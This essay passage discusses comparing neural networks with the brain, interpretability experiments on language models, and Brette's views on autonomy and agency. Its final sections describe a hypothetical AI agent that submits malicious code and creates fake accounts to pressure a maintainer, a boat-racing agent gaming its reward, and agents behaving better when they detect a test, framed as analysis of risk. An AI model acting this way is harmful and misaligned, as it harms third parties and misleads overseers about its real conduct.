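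Many modellers replied in the same journal. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and colleagues, several of whom work on Brain-Score, complained that Bowers and colleagues had offered no better model, and that explaining one laboratory finding at a time would fragment the field. They proposed adding the missing experiments to the shared benchmarks. Tal Golan and colleagues argued, much as neuroconnectionists do, that the failure of a particular network is a reason to build a better one. They also pointed out that networks make predictions for any image, which most psychological theories cannot do. In their response, Bowers and colleagues agreed that deep networks will be important in future models of vision, but still thought researchers were making unjustified claims about existing networks.

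The modellers are right that these failures don't justify giving up on networks. But their replies are a much weaker defence of inferring a shared mechanism from a high average score, which was the critics' main target. Adding controlled experiments to a benchmark will help only if the benchmark reports each network's result on each manipulation.

### Do better networks match the cortex better?

In the 2010s, networks that classified photographs more accurately also tended to predict activity in IT more accurately. Many researchers took this as a sign that engineering and evolution had produced similar solutions. The trend has since weakened. In a 2025 study of scaling, Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and compared them with recordings from four visual areas and with behaviour. As networks grew larger, their agreement with behaviour kept improving,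 but their agreement with neural activity levelled off.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, trained a simple classifier on activity from the visual cortex of monkeys and recorded how strongly the activity for each image favoured one category over another. They did the same for networks and correlated the results image by image. This measure can distinguish two observers who classify every cat correctly but differ over which cats look most like cats. Networks agreed with one another about as well as monkeys agreed with one another, but networks agreed less well with monkeys. Agreement with monkeys fell as the networks' accuracy on a standard set of photographs rose, and training on larger datasets did not restore it.

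Some vision models that learn from photographs without labels, however, come to resemble the human brain in a regular order, matching early sensory areas first and prefrontal areas only after far more training. Such an orderly pattern is probably not an accident of the images, but it doesn't identify the features responsible. Training with backpropagation can also make a network less similar to the early visual cortex while making it slightly more similar to areas that respond to objects.

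Even if training helps, we may not be able to tell from the match which network is the better model. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021) compared nine networks, ranging from 8 to 201 layers, with brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. Trained networks accounted for 57 per cent more of the explainable variation than untrained ones. Reweighting each network's features to fit the brain data improved the match by another 124 per cent. After both steps, all nine did about equally well. The features they share may therefore be important for modelling inferior temporal cortex, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer 8 layers to 201. The large contribution from fitting is also a little worrying, because the weights in that step come from the brain data and not from anything the network learned.

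In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić concludes more generally that different similarity measures match different aspects of a network to the brain, and that RSA doesn't determine which of those aspects matter for recognising objects. For example, Qian and colleagues' measure disagrees with the older scores.

Mapping in both directions makes the test stricter. Suppose a network responds to both shape and texture, and a neuron only to shape. The network can predict the neuron perfectly if texture is given zero weight, but the neuron cannot predict the network's texture units. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) uses this idea. It identifies the kinds of function needed to predict one animal's neural activity from another's, then allows only those functions between model and brain. In mice and people,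 this kept predictions accurate while still distinguishing different brain areas. The method detects a network that has many features in addition to the brain's, but it would not detect the texture network on images A, B and C, because each system predicts the other perfectly on those images.

That requires images on which the candidate models disagree. In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte altered pictures of handwritten digits until two networks confidently gave different answers, then asked people what they saw. Networks that had learned what each digit tends to look like predicted people's answers better than those that had learned only to assign labels, though none predicted them fully. The experiment tested behaviour, but the same approach could work with cortical recordings, and it seems to me more promising than recording responses to another large set of ordinary photographs.

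### Does intervention repair the inference?

Better images can show which features a system responds to, but not whether the responses have any effect on what an animal does. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, argue that neuroscientists usually want to know the latter and rarely have the evidence. Suppose a stimulus s affects behaviour b only by way of recorded activity r. The effect of r on b is then

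cov(s, b) / cov(s, r)

where cov, the covariance, measures how much two quantities vary together. For example, if one extra unit of stimulus adds 2 spikes and turns the animal's head by 6 degrees, each spike is worth 3 degrees. But experimenters record only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons. If neurons they didn't record produce half of the turn, each recorded spike is worth only 1.5 degrees, and the formula still gives 3.

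Jones and Kording list four kinds of evidence that together make a causal claim more believable: the neurons' activity correlates with the stimulus and the behaviour, silencing the neurons stops the behaviour, activating them produces it, and parallel pathways don't show the same activity. They call such experiments beautiful but rare, and say they are generally not feasible in mammals.

Brette answers Jones and Kording with the example of a parking lot, where intervening on one employee at a time gives a misleading result. He thinks researchers should build a model of the whole system that fits all the measurements, instead of trying to establish causal relations between individual measurements. Jones and Kording also call for theories that can deal with circular causes, so the two sides are closer than they seem.

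The parking lot example is a good argument against changing one thing at a time, but not against intervention. If the boss asked all twelve employees to arrive early, the shortage of spaces would be obvious. Experimenters can likewise silence groups of neurons in various combinations. They would need some theory to choose the combinations, as Brette says, but they would also need the interventions to test the theory.

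Researchers can record and change every unit in an artificial network, which they can't do in a brain. Sexton used this access in *Directly interfacing brain and deep networks exposes non-hierarchical visual processing* to set a harder test than shared variance. If a layer corresponds to a brain area, then replacing the layer's activity with suitably mapped activity from that area should still lead the network to recognise the object. Earlier comparisons had matched early visual areas to early layers and later areas to later layers, but in this test all the areas along the visual pathway corresponded best to late layers, perhaps because feedback carries information about objects back to the early areas. This result fits Brette's complaint about one-way sequences.

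This intervention changes only the network, so it shows that the brain's activity contains information the network can use, but not that the brain uses it in the same way. To show that it does, a researcher would have to make corresponding changes in both. If silencing part of a layer made a network confuse faces but not cars, silencing the matching part of IT should make a monkey do the same. If a network predicted a series of such effects, including those of silencing several areas together, there would be good reason to think it shared some of the brain's organisation.

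Networks can already help control brain activity. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used one to design images that would drive chosen sites in a monkey's visual cortex. The images pushed many of these sites beyond the activity that natural images had produced. This is harder than predicting responses to more photographs, because the designed images look unlike anything the network or the monkey had seen. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, Grujičić and Illari consider both this experiment and the one in which brain activity drives a network. They conclude that such methods have improved prediction and control but have not yet explained how the brain recognises objects, because different mechanisms could produce the same results.

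I think a good match on varied images is evidence that a network and a brain area are sensitive to some of the same differences between those images, or to different features that tend to occur together in them. The match can also make the network useful before anyone knows which of these is true. Jones and Kording make a similar allowance for engineers who use brain activity to control a prosthetic device. The engineers need the device to move as its user intends, and for that it doesn't matter whether the recorded neurons would have caused the movement.

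## Can cognition or agency be inferred from what an AI system does?

Most people who use an AI system never see its internal activity and judge it by its answers and actions. They may infer that a system reasoned because it answered correctly, or that it wants something because it keeps working towards a goal. Brette objects to a similar inference about brains, using a distinction that the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev drew in a reply to the article on coding.

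### Acting as if

Many neuroscientists think that people have a "Bayesian brain", which combines new evidence with earlier expectations according to Bayes' theorem:

P(S | r) = P(r | S) P(S) / P(r)

Here P(S) is the probability of some state of the world S before the evidence r arrives, and P(S | r) is its probability afterwards. Suppose a predator is nearby on one evening in ten, and the grass rustles 80 per cent of the time when there is a predator and 20 per cent of the time when there isn't. After a rustle, the probability of a predator is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 per cent. If the grass is quiet, it is about 3 per cent. If fleeing is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 25 per cent, an animal that does this calculation will flee from every rustle and otherwise stay where it is. An animal that runs from rustling grass by reflex will behave the same way without doing the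 calculation.

In *The Bayesian brain*, Rahnev distinguishes the "as if" view, that people behave as if their brains did Bayesian calculations, from the "realist" view, that brains contain the probabilities in Bayes' theorem and combine them as the theorem requires. The usual evidence is that people's judgements are close to optimal, which supports only the "as if" view, and studies find suboptimal judgements at least as often. The realist view also faces a practical difficulty, because a neuron's response to a tilted bar depends on dozens of other things, such as the bar's colour, the lighting and the animal's alertness, and a Bayesian brain would have to average over every combination of them. Ten such variables with ten values each give ten billion combinations.

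On his blog, Brette goes further and overstates the general point, writing that what a device manages to do "bears no relation with how it does it". Different methods can give the same result. One can find π, for example, by arithmetic or by drawing a circle and dividing its measured perimeter by its diameter. But a badly drawn circle would make only the measured answer worse. Likewise, if predators became ten times rarer, the probability of one being there after a rustle would fall to about 4 per cent, so the animal that calculates would stay put while the one with the reflex would still run. A system's mistakes and its responses to changed circumstances are therefore evidence about its mechanism, although they rarely leave only one candidate.

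The history of the brainstem neurons that Franken, Joris and Smith re-examined in 2018 shows how inferring a mechanism from behaviour can go wrong. According to Brette, researchers knew from behaviour that mammals use the difference in loudness between the ears, inferred that the auditory system calculates it, and only then looked for neurons that carried the result. A few authors noticed that the cells they found also responded to a sound's timing, overall level and spectrum, but the explanation survived for decades. The behavioural finding still holds, but the explanation of how mammals use the difference failed.

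One can extend this argument to a *language model*, a network trained to continue text. A model that answers 95 when asked for 36 plus 59 behaves as if it used the method taught in school. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one such model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does this sum. One group of *features*, patterns of activity across many units, tracked the approximate size of the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. The model can add, but neither its answer nor its explanation accurately indicated how it does so.

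### Looking inside a language model

Finding a feature that correlates with the size of a sum is still decoding by an observer, which Brette thinks tells us little about the system itself. Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on a model's features. A model can name the capital of the state that contains Dallas by going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced features that were active for Texas with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

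This shows that later parts of the network use the activity in the way the label "Texas" suggests, which is more than showing that an observer can decode it. Minegishi and colleagues' experiments on matching pictures provide similar evidence. Brette asked whom codes inform, and at least part of the answer here is the rest of the network, which treats the altered state as it would treat a state produced by a question about California. The evidence is incomplete, because Lindsey and colleagues traced the features in a simplified substitute for the network, and their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Brette could also repeat his parking-lot reply that changing one part at a time can mislead us about the whole.

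In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey later tested whether a model can detect such changes in itself. He added the pattern of activity for a particular concept to the model's ordinary activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it rarely reported one when there was none. In the successful trials, the altered state was available to the model as well as to the researcher. But a car's warning light also reports the car's internal state, so the ability to report one isn't sufficient for cognition.

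### Is the right organisation enough?

These experiments matter to functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes, its effects on other mental states and the behaviour it leads to. On this view, pain is roughly a state that is caused by injury, creates a desire for it to stop and leads to wincing or withdrawal. Hilary Putnam, who developed functionalism in the 1960s, argued that an octopus could be in pain even though its brain is very different from ours. If the right pattern of causes and effects is all that matters, a computer could have mental states too.

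Functionalism doesn't imply that correct behaviour is enough for cognition. Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would pass any typed test within that limit by looking up its answers, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. A functionalist can agree, because the machine lacks the internal states that normally connect a question to an answer. So for a functionalist, the Texas experiment is better evidence of cognition than another correct answer would be.

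Some of Brette's own examples fit functionalism quite well, although he seems to reject it when he complains, in his summary of the book, that mainstream theories treat biology as mere "implementation". In his Brain Inspired interview, he points out that half the proteins in a mouse's hippocampus, an area important for memory, are replaced in about a week, while the neurons keep their shape. The organisation of processes outlasts the particular molecules. A functionalist can accept this and ask why the same organisation couldn't exist in another material. The remaining disagreement is about which organisation matters, and Brette thinks that a description of inputs, outputs and the steps between them leaves out the most important part.

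### Where norms come from

That part is *autonomy*. An organism can do well or badly, and Brette thinks a theory of cognition has to explain what makes this so. Control theory, the engineering theory of systems that correct their own errors, describes a loop between a system and its surroundings, and it includes a purpose in the form of a desired state. But someone outside the system usually chooses that state, and the theory doesn't model that person. A thermostat set to 5 degrees by mistake works as well as one set to 20.

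In an organism, by contrast, the standard comes from what the organism must do to keep existing. A living cell must constantly take in energy to maintain its structure, or it falls apart. Brette traces much goal-directed behaviour, though perhaps not all, to this fact. The standard also changes, because the body adjusts the levels it maintains according to what it needs.

Brette connects autonomy with representation through Bickhard's idea of anticipation. To know where a sound came from is to expect, for example, that a particular eye movement will bring its source into the centre of view. An animal that makes the movement and doesn't find the source there can discover its mistake, which Bickhard calls a *system-detectable error*. An animal that had only a code for the angle of the source would have nothing to check the code against. What an animal anticipates also depends on the kind of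 animal it is. Brette mentions a children's book in which a frog takes a potty for a bathtub, a dog takes it for a bowl and a mouse takes it for a slide.

Brette argues on his blog that prediction alone does not produce goals. He is criticising the *free energy principle*, the theory that organisms act and learn so as to minimise surprise. Suppose an animal finds food on 20 per cent of its searches and never finds any if it sits still. The average surprise of an outcome, −Σ p log₂ p, is about 0.72 bits for searching and 0 for sitting, so an animal that only wanted to avoid surprise would sit still and starve. Supporters of the theory answer that the animal expects to have food and acts to make this true. Brette replies that if the animal learns at all, it will soon stop expecting food. Supporters could answer that evolution has fixed this expectation so that experience can't remove it, but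 then the goal comes from evolution and not from minimising surprise.

This argument is relevant to language models, although Brette doesn't apply it to them. Developers first train these models to make the next word of a text as unsurprising as possible, and by his reasoning this would not give a model goals of its own. It could still give the model goal-directed behaviour, since a good predictor of what a determined person would write can produce the plans such a person would make. Developers then usually train the model further with rewards, so prediction isn't the only thing that shapes it.

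### What Brette says about AI

Brette says little about AI directly. No chapter or section of his 2026 book has AI or language models in its title. His fullest remarks come near the end of the Brain Inspired interview, after a listener asked what his thinking meant for AI. In his answer, he didn't mention language models by name. He said that he doesn't usually write about AI, that he had nothing very original to add and that he agreed with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI.

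He was sceptical that anyone could, even in principle, engineer a machine that was alive, conscious or an agent, but he called himself agnostic because he didn't think he had a very good argument. He was much firmer that current AI is not heading there. He saw "nothing in any current AI that looks even remotely as an autonomous agent", meaning something that has its own goals and wants things. A machine's goal, he said, is whatever the programmer sets, and living systems are the only things known to have intrinsic goals. He thought getting further would take completely new principles rather than more matrix calculations. He called the claims of company leaders more propaganda than science, since they sell the products.

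Johannes Jaeger, of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, goes further. Introducing an interview with him, the neuroscience news site The Transmitter summarises his view that living things have to keep regenerating themselves and judging what matters for staying alive, which AI "does not and cannot" do. Brette's agnosticism seems easier to defend, because an argument that present machines lack self-maintenance doesn't show that no machine could have it.

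His doubts about autonomy also don't imply a limit on what AI systems can achieve. A system could outperform every human mathematician without having any goals of its own in his sense, so new achievements don't refute him.

### Agents that learn in a loop

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who also replied to Brette's article on coding, thought Brette was arguing to people who already agreed with him. In his view, Alan Turing had already shown that explaining cognition means finding a causal mechanism that can do what people can do. Harnad doesn't think computation alone is such a mechanism. Since 1990 he has written about the *symbol grounding problem*, which he illustrates with someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. He therefore proposes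 a harder test than conversation. To pass it, a robot would have to deal with the things its words refer to as capably as a person does.

Harnad admits that even such a robot might not feel anything. Brette replies with an example from the television series *Bewitched*, in which a witch freezes everyone around her and they later carry on without noticing. If a brain state were enough for an experience, he argues, the frozen people would have the same experience the whole time, which seems wrong to him. The example illustrates his view that perceiving is an activity, but it proves little, because people who did have an experience while frozen couldn't form a memory of it.

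*Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (Santoro, Hill and colleagues, 2019) is also about grounding through action. The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, agreed with Brette that codes matter little. DeepMind's developers specified the goal of the Go-playing program AlphaGo and how it interacts with the game, plans and learns, without relying on a theory of neural codes. Codes can still emerge from training without anyone designing them. For example, networks trained to navigate have developed units that resemble grid cells, which are neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around.

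Santoro and colleagues also argued that an intelligent agent can't be understood as a set of responses to given stimuli, because its own decisions determine what it observes and learns from next. They thought these interactions give its representations their meaning. Brette welcomed the argument but didn't say whether such agents have cognition.

They seem to meet some of his conditions. Many agents learn an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if they take action a in situation s. After acting, they calculate an error

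δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent expected 10 from an action, received 2 and now expects 5 from its best next action. With γ at 0.9, the error is 2 + 4.5 − 10 = −3.5, so the agent lowers its estimate. This is an anticipation of what will follow from an action, and the agent can detect that it was wrong without an outside observer. A language model that writes a program, runs it and corrects it when it fails does something similar within a task, even if its weights stay fixed.

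Such agents don't meet Brette's condition about norms. Engineers supply the reward r, and AlphaGo continues to exist in the same way whether it wins or loses. A robot that had to find its own electricity would come a little closer, since failure would stop it, but it still wouldn't produce or repair its own parts. One might object that people also get many goals from parents and teachers, and that these goals are no less their own. Brette can answer that a child is already a living thing with needs when the teaching starts. This explains how the child differs from AlphaGo, but not why a goal acquired from outside could never become a system's own.

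### Two senses of agency

Brette uses "agency" to mean having norms that one produces oneself. People who worry about dangerous AI agents, however, usually mean a system that reliably brings about some outcome in varied circumstances and tries another way when blocked. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to assume that it wants to win. The prediction works whether or not the computer has any needs, as long as it acts as if it had a goal.

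Suppose an AI agent with internet access submits malicious code to a stranger's software project, then creates fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When someone asks the agent separately about such an attack, it says the attack would be harmful.

Brette's argument doesn't make such behaviour less likely or less dangerous. The maintainer would face the same malicious code whether or not the system that sent it had interests of its own. Brette's remark that a machine's goal is whatever the programmer sets is not reassuring either, because the training objective programmers set can produce behaviour they never wanted. In 2016, for example, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race.

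The "as if" distinction also matters for predicting behaviour. The imagined agent's answers are evidence of how it responds to questions about harm, but they can be poor evidence of how it acts during a task. Someone who had seen only those answers might conclude that it had a norm against attacking strangers and would act on it. Its actions in similar tasks are a better, though imperfect, basis for prediction. If an agent behaves better because it treats the situation as a test, its behaviour in tests may be a misleading guide to what it will do elsewhere. To check for this, researchers could look for internal features that are active when the agent treats a situation as a test, suppress them and see whether its behaviour changes.
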